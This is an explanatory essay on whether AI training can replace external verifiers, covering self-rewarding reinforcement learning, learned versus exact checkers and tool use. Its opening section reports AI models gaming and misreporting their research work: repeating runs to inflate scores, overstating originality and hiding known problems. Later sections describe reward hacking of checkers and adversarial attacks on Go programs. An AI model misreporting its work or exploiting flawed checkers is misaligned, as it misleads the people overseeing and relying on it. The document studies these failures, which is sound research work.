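Open-ended research has no answer key, and a model can misreport its work even when it has noticed a problem in it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of such work by the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human-designed method that neither model had seen. Adjusted for slower training, Sol's improvement was 15% of the human method's, and it apparently came from copying earlier techniques. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

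Both models' reports overstated the results. When the models stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If the scores of such runs vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five will be about 1.2 points above average, even if the method does nothing. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both reports also presented the methods as more original than they were.

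The transcripts show that both models had recognised that the repeats would falsely raise their scores, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Owen and Bye leave open how far the models' behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence. In any case, better error detection alone would not have fixed the reports, because the models had already identified the problem and did not disclose it properly.

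A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher on the same test but still left out important information. Its training data probably included the human method, and the model built its solution from a partial version of that method without mentioning it.

Other reports describe similar behaviour. According to Research & Development World, OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for GPT-5.6 that there were cases of the model "cheating on tasks and fabricating research results". *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable cut the record time for training a small image classifier from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. The improvement was real, but Fable also exploited loopholes in the task, sometimes knowingly and sometimes not, and people had to regrade its solutions to identify the real gains.

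## Can a model's own judgement replace the verifier during training?

If training had moved a whole verifier into a model, the model could grade its own answers and keep improving without an external verifier. Developers would like this to work because many tasks have no checker and answer keys take experts' time to write. *From Verification to Internalization* (2026) argues for shifting from outside checkers to signals inside the model. Researchers have tried basing rewards on agreement among a model's sampled answers, its confidence, its verdicts on its own work, and the verdicts of a critic trained alongside the model.

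### Rewarding the most popular answer

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, replaced the answer key in RLVR with a vote. A seven-billion-parameter model wrote 32 solutions to each mathematics problem, and each solution earned 1 if its final answer matched the most common one, and 0 otherwise. When trained on two sets of problems, the model reached about the same peak accuracy on held-out contests as it did with the real answers. On a third, harder set, accuracy at first rose just as fast as with the real answers, but peaked after 400 to 600 steps at about three-quarters of the level they eventually produced. Accuracy then collapsed, with the model writing nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

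A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can collapse into always giving the same answer, since this maximizes the reward. Stopping training early avoids the collapse, but Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop, which brings outside information back in.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) worked out that training on majority votes strengthens whichever answer the model already prefers on a problem. As in ordinary RLVR, ideal training multiplies the weight of every rewarded answer by e^(1/*b*), but the rewarded answer is now the most popular one. Suppose a model gives one wrong answer 50% of the time, the right answer 30%, and other answers 20%. With *b* = 0.25, ideal training raises the popular wrong answer to 98% and cuts the right one to 1%. If the right answer had been the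 most popular, it would have risen to 98% instead.

In experiments on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, He and colleagues tuned five rewards based on votes or confidence, and nearly every run eventually got worse. Even the most stable settings they found led to collapse after about 1,000 steps. The time to collapse varied across seven models, and those that lasted longer also gained more from ordinary RLVR, which suggests that self-made rewards work for as long as the model's existing preferences are good.

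Training runs on 128 problems or fewer did not collapse within 600 steps. He and colleagues think the model memorised answers to those few problems and otherwise changed little. Votes on a small set also become unanimous quickly, which may have helped prevent collapse. Once all solutions to a problem agree, they earn the same reward, so the problem no longer changes the weights.

### Rewarding confidence

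Voting needs answers that a program can compare, which rules out most programming tasks, because two correct programs can look quite different. Confidence rewards avoid the comparison. One version gives an answer of *T* tokens the reward

*r* = (1/*T*) Σₜ ln *p*ₜ,

where *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the token it wrote at step *t*. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 earns −0.11, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.5 earns −0.69. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is right.

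Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, compared four rewards of this kind with ordinary RLVR, which ran each program against tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems. The best confidence reward reached 16.6% on a programming benchmark after 30 steps, while RLVR reached 15.4% after 100. But scores for all four then levelled off or declined, and one had fallen to 9.3% by step 200. The models had learned to give short answers, which are easier to be confident about. Their responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to about 1,000 or fewer by step 100, while those of the RLVR model stayed at about 5,300. Starting RLVR from a confidence-trained model worked no better than starting it from scratch.

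### Why wrong votes can still help

He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which the model's most popular answer was almost always wrong and trained the model on its votes. Its accuracy on other contests still rose, which does not fit the idea that voting only sharpens preferences.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by looking at whole batches of problems. A training step adds up the updates from all the problems in a batch and applies the total to one set of weights. At practical batch sizes, a problem's own update accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. Wrong labels therefore do little harm unless many of them push the weights in the same direction.

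Suppose a batch has 100 problems, and each correct label pushes the weights one unit in a direction that improves the model's mathematics generally. The vote is wrong on 20 problems for unrelated reasons, such as a dropped minus sign in one and a misread definition in another. Each wrong label pushes the weights one unit in its own direction, at right angles to all the other pushes. By Pythagoras' theorem, the errors add up to √20, or about 4.5 units, against 80 useful ones, so the update points about 3° away from the correct direction. In a batch of 10,000 problems with the same error rate, the errors add up to about 45 units against 8,000, and the deviation falls to about 0.3°.

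Now suppose that all 20 mistakes have the same cause, such as counting ordered arrangements when order doesn't matter. The wrong labels all push in the same direction and add up to 20 units, so the update is 14° off. A larger batch does not help. With 10,000 problems, the wrong labels add up to 2,000 units against 8,000, and the update is still 14° off. Each step also makes the model more likely to repeat the mistake.

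Measurements on five models supported the first case. After correcting for sampling noise, Wilson and colleagues could not distinguish the direction of the majority-vote update from the direction of the update using real answers. They then deliberately corrupted correct labels. Randomly reversing up to 30% of the rewards left the direction intact. When they reversed 20% by a shared rule based on response length, the cosine between the corrupted and correct directions fell from 1 to 0.29. At 31% it was negative, so training would have made the model worse. This is strong evidence that shared errors do damage, but the errors tested were artificial. Wilson and colleagues predict the same effect for widespread misconceptions but did not test it.

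Training with votes also improved accuracy less than training with real answers. After 20 steps, the accuracy of single answers on 500 mathematics problems had risen by 23.7 percentage points with votes and 26.2 with real answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples had risen by 2.6 points with votes and 9.9 with real answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give its usual answer more consistently, while real answers did more to change its usual answer.

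These runs were too short to show a collapse after hundreds of steps. However, a model that gives every problem the same answer is an extreme case of shared error, which averaging over a batch can't remove. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training is more stable when the reward does not come directly from the current model. But this may make training less effective, because Wilson and colleagues found that votes from a frozen copy of the starting model produced much less of the useful update, even though they were nearly as accurate.

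### The model as its own judge

A model can also read its own answer and judge it. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on instruction following, where prompts contain requirements such as a length limit or a forbidden word. The researchers started with a seven-billion-parameter model from Cohere and 56,339 prompts. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no questions. The Cohere model wrote several responses and judged each one against every item on the checklist. Its reward rose with the share of items it marked as satisfied. A program could check all these requirements exactly, but the researchers reserved it for testing.

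Suppose a model judges its own response to a prompt that asks for three bullet points, a mention of Paris, and no use of the word "travel". If the response breaks only the last rule, a fair judge passes two of the three items. The model can get a higher reward by leaving the word out or by overlooking it when judging. Training can change either behaviour, since both depend on the same weights, and the reward is the same in both cases. Without safeguards, the model came to accept almost everything. Its rewards rose while its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

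Dash and colleagues then added two stabilisers. They trained the model as a judge on examples with known labels and on its own recent responses for which its repeated verdicts mostly agreed. They also penalised "yes" verdicts on selected items from responses that had failed part of the checklist.

| Source of the rewards | Training steps | IFEval score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9 |
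| The model itself, no stabilisers | 400 | 55.1 |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8 |
| The model itself, with stabilisers | 100 | 77.0 |
| Separate model, 20 billion parameters | 500 | 84.2 |
| Separate model, 120 billion parameters | 500 | 85.0 |
| Exact checker | 500 | 88.9 |

The frozen copy could not become more lenient, yet training on its verdicts produced no improvement. So besides preventing the collapse, the judge must also supply information that the generator doesn't already use. In the stabilised version, labelled examples and DeepSeek-R1's checklists supplied some of that information from outside. The gain was still only about three points, compared with 11 for the larger separate judge. The self-judged runs were shorter, but the larger judge had already brought the model to 84.0% by step 200. Dash and colleagues do not report whether the stabilised version would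 have kept improving after step 100.

Self-judging works better when checking is much easier than solving. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, and checking an expression takes only arithmetic. He and colleagues trained models on this puzzle using the models' own verdicts as rewards. Around step 200, the verdicts became less accurate as the model began to exploit its own judging mistakes, but accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles solved kept rising. A version already trained to follow instructions went from solving just over 60% of puzzles to more than 80%. The method was still fragile, since the base version of the same model succeeded with only one of two prompts for the judge.

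Developers also mix self-judging with outside checks. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi AI service, says it trained its K2 model to score its own work against written criteria on tasks such as research reports, and also trained it on tasks with verifiable rewards.

### Training a proof-writer to admit its mistakes

DeepSeek made the most ambitious attempt to put a verifier and a generator into the same weights. A proof written in ordinary language has no final answer to compare with a key, and a model trained on final answers often accepts bad proofs. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-part training process.

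The researchers first trained a verifier. A model wrote proofs for problems drawn from a set of 17,503, mostly from competitions, and mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs, giving 1 for a complete proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier learned to list a proof's flaws and predict its score. Its reward was 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, where *s* was the mathematicians' score and *s*′ was the predicted score.

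A verifier could still earn this reward if it correctly gave a bad proof 0 but invented the flaw. Mathematicians therefore also scored the verifier's written analyses, and the researchers trained a meta-verifier on those scores to judge whether the flaws were real and justified the verdict. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score. The meta-verifier's average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

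The generator came next. When Shao and colleagues asked it to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to declare the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. They changed this by rewarding honesty. For a response in the required format, the reward was

*R* = 0.76 *s* + 0.24 (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) *m*,

where *s* is now the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ the generator's own score, and *m* the quality of its self-assessment. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect earns 0. If it admits the failure and explains it accurately, it earns 0.24. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the best strategy is to find and repair flaws before answering.

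As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, and the verifier needed new labels to keep up. Shao and colleagues produced these labels by running the verifier many times on each new proof and using repeated meta-verification to test every flaw it reported. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score held up, the proof received that score. If no reported flaw survived, it received a score of 1. The researchers discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and spot checks found that its labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

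The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. The model used the same weights to write and check its proofs, but it needed many attempts and checks for each problem. It started with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

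Outside information came from the mathematicians' scores for proofs and analyses, and later from the spot checks. Shao and colleagues do not give results for each round, so it is unclear how much the model gained after human labelling stopped. Also, if every analysis misses the same flaw, the automatic procedure labels the proof correct and trains the next verifier to accept it, and more sampling can't remove this kind of shared error.

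### Learning from answers that people wrote

Some methods remove the verifier but keep human answers. In *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) let the model write its reasoning, then insert the reference answer and use the model's probability for it as the reward. The answer key therefore still determines which answer the model is trained to favour. If the model would give that answer 80% of the time after some reasoning, the reward is 0.8. RLVR would sample an answer and give a reward of 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, which also averages 0.8. The two methods therefore have the same objective when only one string counts as correct. On a multi-subject test, a 1.7-billion-parameter model improved from 33.3% to 46.9%, compared with 47.0% for training with a learned verifier.

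*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that trains one model as both a generator and a critic. The critic is shown an expert's answer and the generator's answer to the same question. It earns a reward for identifying the expert's, and the generator earns one if the critic picks the generator's instead. The critic can also declare a tie, which gives both a partial reward.

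On a version of Countdown, RARO reached 54.4%, compared with 57.7% for RLVR and 40.7% for imitating the expert answers. On harder mathematics, a seven-billion-parameter model trained with RARO reached 57.5%, compared with 66.2% for RLVR and 49.3% for the best other method without a verifier. RARO also helped in poetry, where no verifier exists. GPT-5 preferred the RARO model's poem to the expert's 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for the model trained by imitation.

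Performance on the mathematics problems rose steadily during training, without a collapse. One reason is probably that the expert answers stay fixed, so the critic can't earn rewards just by becoming lenient. When Cai and colleagues stopped showing the critic examples from earlier in training, a smaller model's accuracy on these problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%. But the critic is rewarded for picking the expert's answer even when the model's is better, so the method gives the model little reward for surpassing the experts.

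## What is lost when a learned checker replaces an exact one?

A sound verifier's guarantee covers every proposal, whatever its source. If VAL accepts a plan, even a randomly generated one, the plan works under the rules in the domain description. A learned verifier has only an error rate measured on a particular set of proposals, and that rate can change when proposals come from a different source.

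The usual claim for a learned verifier is that its verdict is wrong with probability at most ε when the problem and the answer come from a distribution *D*, whereas an exact checker's soundness doesn't depend on *D*.

*D* matters because developers train these verifiers on examples. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard recipe as collecting right and wrong solutions from one fixed language model and fine-tuning another model to tell them apart. The paper's own verifier writes a critique before answering "Yes" or "No". On two word-manipulation tasks, using it to choose among several solutions raised the share of problems solved from 5% to 45.3%, close to what a perfect verifier would have achieved. The test problems were longer than those in training, so a learned verifier can generalise to some extent. But the generator was fixed, so it never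 adapted to the verifier.

### One right proposal in a hundred

Suppose 1% of a generator's proposals are right, and a learned checker accepts 95% of right proposals and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 95 of the 100 right ones and 495 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so only 95 of the 590 accepted proposals, or 16%, are right. Someone who samples until this checker accepts a proposal will need about 17 samples on average and get a right answer 16% of the time. With an exact checker, which accepts every right proposal and no wrong ones, the search takes 100 samples on average, but the answer is always right.

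Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula for a budget of *N* samples. If *a* is the probability that a sample is both right and accepted, and *s* is the probability that it is accepted, the chance of submitting a right answer is

(*a*/*s*) (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ).

Here *a* = 0.0095 and *s* = 0.059.

| Samples | Right answer submitted, learned checker (%) | Right answer submitted, exact checker (%) |
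|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.3 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 16.1 | 63.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.1 | over 99.9 |

With ten samples, the exact and learned checkers give similar results, because usually none of the samples is correct. With more samples, results keep improving with the exact checker but stay at 16% with the learned one. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) raised this problem for unit tests and language-model judges, whose false positives limit what repeated sampling can achieve.

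### What happens when the generator improves

Acceptance multiplies the odds that a proposal is right by 0.95/0.05, or 19. Odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99, which gives the 16% above. If half the proposals are right, odds of 1 to 1 become 19 to 1, and 95% of accepted proposals are right. A better generator narrows the loss from 84 percentage points to 5. To reach 95% with the weak generator, the checker could accept only about one in every 2,000 wrong proposals.

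This assumes that the checker still catches 95% of mistakes when the generator improves, and it often doesn't. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and used a larger set of tests to find wrong programs that had passed the original tests. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A stronger model's wrong programs probably tend to fail only in unusual cases, which a small set of tests misses. If the checker in the example accepted 31% of wrong proposals, the 95% would fall to 75%.

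For checkers that output a score, recalibration can remove this effect. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models accepted wrong answers from a 70-billion-parameter model more often than wrong answers from an eight-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar set the threshold separately for each generator, so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 did, about what chance would produce.

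Real judges can also be far more lenient than the one in the example. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, relying on one randomly chosen verdict from eight language-model judges meant accepting 50.7% of wrong answers. Taking the majority of nine such verdicts raised this to 53.4%, because most of the judges accepted many of the same wrong answers. On difficult science questions, where the judges' mistakes overlapped less, taking the majority let through a quarter fewer wrong answers than relying on a single verdict.

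### Training against the checker

In the reweighting formula for ideal RLVR, training with a penalty strength of *b* = 0.25 multiplies the weight of every accepted answer by 54.6. With an exact checker, the share of right answers would rise from 1% to 36%. With a learned checker that always accepts the same 5% of wrong answers, it would rise to only 12%, while those accepted wrong answers would grow from 5% of the model's output to 65%. The share of the model's mistakes that the learned checker catches would fall from 95% to 26%, even though the checker itself hasn't changed.

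This calculation understates the danger because it treats each problem separately. The model has to work out a right answer for each problem, but a single phrase that gets wrong answers accepted may work on all of them. Suppose the model solves half its problems. With the same checker, its real attempts pass 50% of the time (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5). Training therefore favours a phrase that always passes, and the share of right answers can fall below its starting level.

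Researchers first studied this closely with reward models trained on human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. When they picked the best of many samples, the true score followed

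*R* = *d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and optimising further makes the answers worse.

### What theory says about learned verifiers

Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked how many examples it takes to learn a verifier for step-by-step reasoning. The verifier reads a problem and the steps so far, then accepts or rejects the latest step. The learner is given *n* candidate verifiers, one of which is assumed to be perfect, and *m* pieces of reasoning, each with the first faulty step marked. It picks a candidate that judges all *m* pieces correctly.

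A candidate that errs on at least a share ε of reasoning from this source gets all *m* examples right with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The chance that any such candidate survives is therefore at most *n*(1 − ε)ᵐ, which is below δ if

*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln *n* + ln(1/δ)).

With about a million candidate verifiers (2²⁰), 370 training examples are enough to be 99% confident that the chosen verifier's error rate is at most 5%. But this guarantee applies only to reasoning from the same source as the examples, and the paper warns that it is "not secure against adaptive use". If the verifier rejects a step and the generator tries others until one passes, the reasoning may no longer resemble the training data.

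A stronger goal is a verifier that, on most problems, rejects all faulty reasoning, whatever its source. If each problem has only a few right solutions, the training data includes them all, and the set of possible steps is finite, the number of problems needed follows the same formula, because the learner can treat any departure from those solutions as an error. If problems have many right solutions and the learner sees one at random for each, it can safely accept a step only if every candidate that fits the data accepts it. In the worst case, the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to *n* rather than log *n*.

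*Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the reasoning comes from a fixed source. Its learner judges pieces of reasoning one at a time, in any order an opponent might choose, and after each verdict learns where the first error was. Passing a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most log₂ *n* mistakes, or 20 for the million candidates, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that must never make a soundness mistake can make up to *n* − 1 completeness mistakes, or about a million.

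In the worst case, each candidate rejects a different single piece of reasoning. The cautious learner has to reject every piece until someone confirms that the piece is right. If the learner may make one soundness mistake, it can accept everything until the faulty piece turns up, and then it knows which candidate is perfect. Requiring perfect soundness can therefore lead to far more total mistakes than allowing one soundness mistake. For any set of a million candidates, allowing one lowers the paper's bound on total mistakes to 1,447.

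The paper also proves that such a verifier can make a weak generator reliable. If each step is right with probability 0.5, a 20-step solution is fully correct about once in a million attempts. The combined system samples each step repeatedly until the verifier accepts one, and answers "I don't know" if none passes in time. Its probability of giving a wrong solution is at most εₛ, which depends on the verifier's soundness mistakes and is zero if it makes none. Completeness mistakes mainly produce more "I don't know" answers.

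This result needs strong assumptions. One candidate verifier must be perfect, and the problems must keep coming from the same distribution. During training, an expert must locate the verifier's errors, or the training data must include every correct solution to each problem. The verifier must also learn from the reasoning the generator produces in response to its verdicts. If it trains only on exchanges between the generator and a perfect verifier, its training data won't include the generator's responses when correct reasoning is rejected, and it can make many more soundness mistakes.

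The theorem allows the generator to respond to rejections within a problem but assumes that it is otherwise fixed. It therefore supports using a learned verifier to filter a particular generator's outputs. It gives no guarantee if the verifier's verdicts also train that generator, because RLVR changes the generator's weights at every step.

### Rules and models as sources of reward

Rule-based checkers for mathematics, which compare a final answer with a known one, mostly err by rejecting right answers in an unexpected format. Language-model checkers more often accept wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites a comparison of the two kinds of checker on 500 mathematics problems. The rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while the language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of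 wrong ones.

These rates alone don't determine how training will go. In the running example, if the checker's errors are random, the average reward is 0.95 for a right answer and 0.05 for a wrong one. GRPO compares answers only with others in their group, so training depends on the difference between these averages, which has shrunk from 1 to 0.9. Error rates that ruin a long search therefore barely weaken the training signal. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of questions, and a seven-billion-parameter model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without reversals. Other models tolerated much less noise.

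In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested errors that a model can learn to exploit. They trained models on decimal arithmetic, where a program can check answers exactly, and added specific faults to the checker. When the checker made random errors or wrongly rejected a common answer format, learning was delayed but the final result changed little. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, and one model learned to answer in Chinese.

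Wrongful acceptances did more damage. Gupta and Joshi report that a model that reached 85.6% with the exact checker levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". With "Certainly", the model put the word in front of mostly correct reasoning, but with "python" it learned to write code that was never run, followed by an arbitrary number.

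The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. A checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low caused a plateau. When Egashira and colleagues made it accept errors in only one direction, it was wrong less often at the start, but the models ended up worse. Using the exact checker every ten steps mostly prevented a plateau, but preventing a collapse required using it every second step.

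The same thing can happen with a real learned verifier. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, found that when rule-based checkers accepted a mathematics answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But these checkers recognised only 86% of right answers on average, and stronger models' answers caused them more trouble. The researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with three versions of the reward:

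| Source of reward | Best average accuracy (%) | Did the model learn to exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 55.0 | no |
| Rules, with a small language model rechecking rejected answers | 57.3 | no |
| Rules, with the same small model fine-tuned as a verifier | 55.6 | yes, after about 450 steps |

Fine-tuning had made the small verifier more accurate on a fixed set of answers, but also easier to fool. The model in training learned to earn rewards by answering with a single opening brace or long stretches of gibberish, and its accuracy then collapsed. Another learned verifier, which gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, showed no sign of being exploited in a similar run. Even without fine-tuning, meaningless symbols fooled the small verifier 23.6% of the time in separate tests, so the model trained against it may not have found the weakness.

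*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where rewards from a hand-written check made models worse, while rewards from a learned judge, a language model, did no measurable harm. The researchers trained four-billion-parameter models to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, a task small enough for a program to compute every correct reason. An exact reward raised the quality of the explanations from 0.73 to 0.87. The hand-written check tested whether the cited reasons were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Models trained on it learned to cite about eight features when only three mattered, and the check's score reached 0.94 while the true quality fell to 0.67. The effect went in the same direction in repeat runs, though its size varied.

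### How trained opponents beat Go programs

The experiments above used fairly small models. Go lets us test learned evaluation in a system that plays far better than any human. KataGo, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's approach, searches using the exact rules, whereas MuZero uses learned dynamics. KataGo therefore makes no errors about which moves are legal or who has won a finished game, but it relies on a network to estimate who is ahead in unfinished positions.

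In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacking program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can easily beat the attacking program. Its main strategy was to lead KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones and then surround that group. KataGo's network rated the group as safe until it was too late to save. More search made the attack less effective but did not stop it. Human experts learned the strategy and used it to beat top programs without a computer's help.

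The exact rules could not prevent this because, if the capture lies beyond the end of the search, every line ends in the same mistaken estimate. Ordinary opponents rarely produce such positions, so KataGo's games against itself had done little to train its network to judge them.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on hand-made examples of the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring strategy. Training on past mistakes had therefore only partly corrected KataGo's evaluation. A generator trained on a learned checker's rewards puts similar pressure on the checker, because it is rewarded for repeating any mistake the checker accepts.

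### Exact checkers and their specifications

An exact checker has a different weakness from a learned one, because it guarantees only that its specification is met. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that could not be proved. In a system that translated answers into Lean before proving them, only 84.5% of the accepted answers were correct.

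Software tests have larger gaps. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, an automated attacker wrote patches known to be wrong that still passed the tests on 28.5% of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software bugs. One mathematics checker accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Models can also learn to exploit these checkers. On a set of logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, the checker tested only whether the predictions were right, and some models trained with RLVR learned to list the predictions without finding a rule.

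It is hard to show that no such gaps remain. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tests reward checkers before training by generating wrong answers the checkers might accept. It cautions that finding no false acceptances shows only that there were none among the generated cases.

An error in a specification is easier to correct than an error in a network. People can read the specification, and once they add a missing rule, it applies to every proposal from every generator. The Go defences fixed the known failures of a learned evaluation, but close variants of the same attacks still worked.

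## Why do models trained with tools keep calling external checkers?

Developers train models to call external programs more skilfully. A model would not need to call a program if training had moved all of the program's work into the model's weights. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model writes code partway through its chain of thought, an outside interpreter runs the code, and the model reads the result before continuing. The interpreter can serve as a simulator, computing what a program does, or as a verifier, testing a proposed answer.

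### Learning when to call

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model to work this way. If *h*ₜ is the text so far and *c*ₜ is the code that the model has just written, the interpreter *I* returns *r*ₜ = *I*(*c*ₜ), and the model continues from the combined text

*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ + *c*ₜ + *r*ₜ.

As in other RLVR training, the reward depends only on the final answer, so useful and pointless tool calls in the same response receive the same credit.

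The interpreter's output becomes part of the text, but Bai and colleagues leave it out of the training loss to keep training stable. Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, write out this masked loss for the stage in which a model imitates worked examples:

*L* = −(1/Σⱼ δⱼ) Σⱼ δⱼ ln *P*(*x*ⱼ | *x*₁, …, *x*ⱼ₋₁),

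where δⱼ is 1 if token *x*ⱼ belongs to the example's reasoning or code and 0 if it came from the interpreter. Suppose an example uses a loop to count the whole numbers up to 10 million that are divisible by 7, and the interpreter prints 1,428,571. The model trains on the loop and on the text that follows, but not on the printed number. It may learn to predict some results anyway, but the loss doesn't reward it for doing so.

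A model trained with a code interpreter learns when to call it and how to use its output. In *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1, which had trained mainly on text, used code on about half of a set of problems when prompted to, and on 90% after a one-sentence hint. But it often worked through a long calculation in text before calling the interpreter, or rechecked Python's arithmetic afterwards. The team inserted corrective hints at these points in solutions to 30 problems and fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on the edited solutions. That model then used about 30% fewer tokens, while its average accuracy on five mathematics tests barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.8%.

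More calls do not necessarily mean better answers. In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) tried to make an eight-billion-parameter model call the interpreter earlier by adding a bonus to the reward, but training became unstable. When every answer in a GRPO group is right, the rewards differ only by the bonus, so about half of the correct answers get a negative advantage. Lin and Xu fixed this by adding a capped bonus to the advantage instead. The first call then came about 1,000 tokens into the response instead of 4,000, and the average number of calls rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy on the 2025 AIME stayed about the same.

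Skilled tool use also seems to involve some self-checking. Payoungkhamdee and colleagues found that models that did better with an interpreter were more likely to check intermediate results, revise failed attempts and work backwards from the goal. Adding examples of these behaviours to the training data improved two of three models and made the third, Qwen3-8B, worse.

### How much fits in one pass

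One reason to keep the interpreter is the amount of computation it can do. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass can perform only a limited number of steps that depend on one another. Without the interpreter, a longer calculation has to be written out in the chain of thought, which uses tokens at every step.

To measure what a model can do without written reasoning, researchers ask it for an immediate answer. A model's 50% time horizon is the time people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported that this horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.0 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. A previous study using the same tests had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

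The estimate for Astra is rough because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the main set of 31 gave a horizon of 2.5 hours. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the horizon to about 19 minutes. A commenter questioned this assumption. Sixteen benchmarks gave usable estimates of their own, ranging from 15 seconds to 2.6 hours, with a median of two or three minutes. Requiring Astra to succeed 80% of the time instead of half lowers its horizon to about a minute and a half, with the imaginary benchmarks included.

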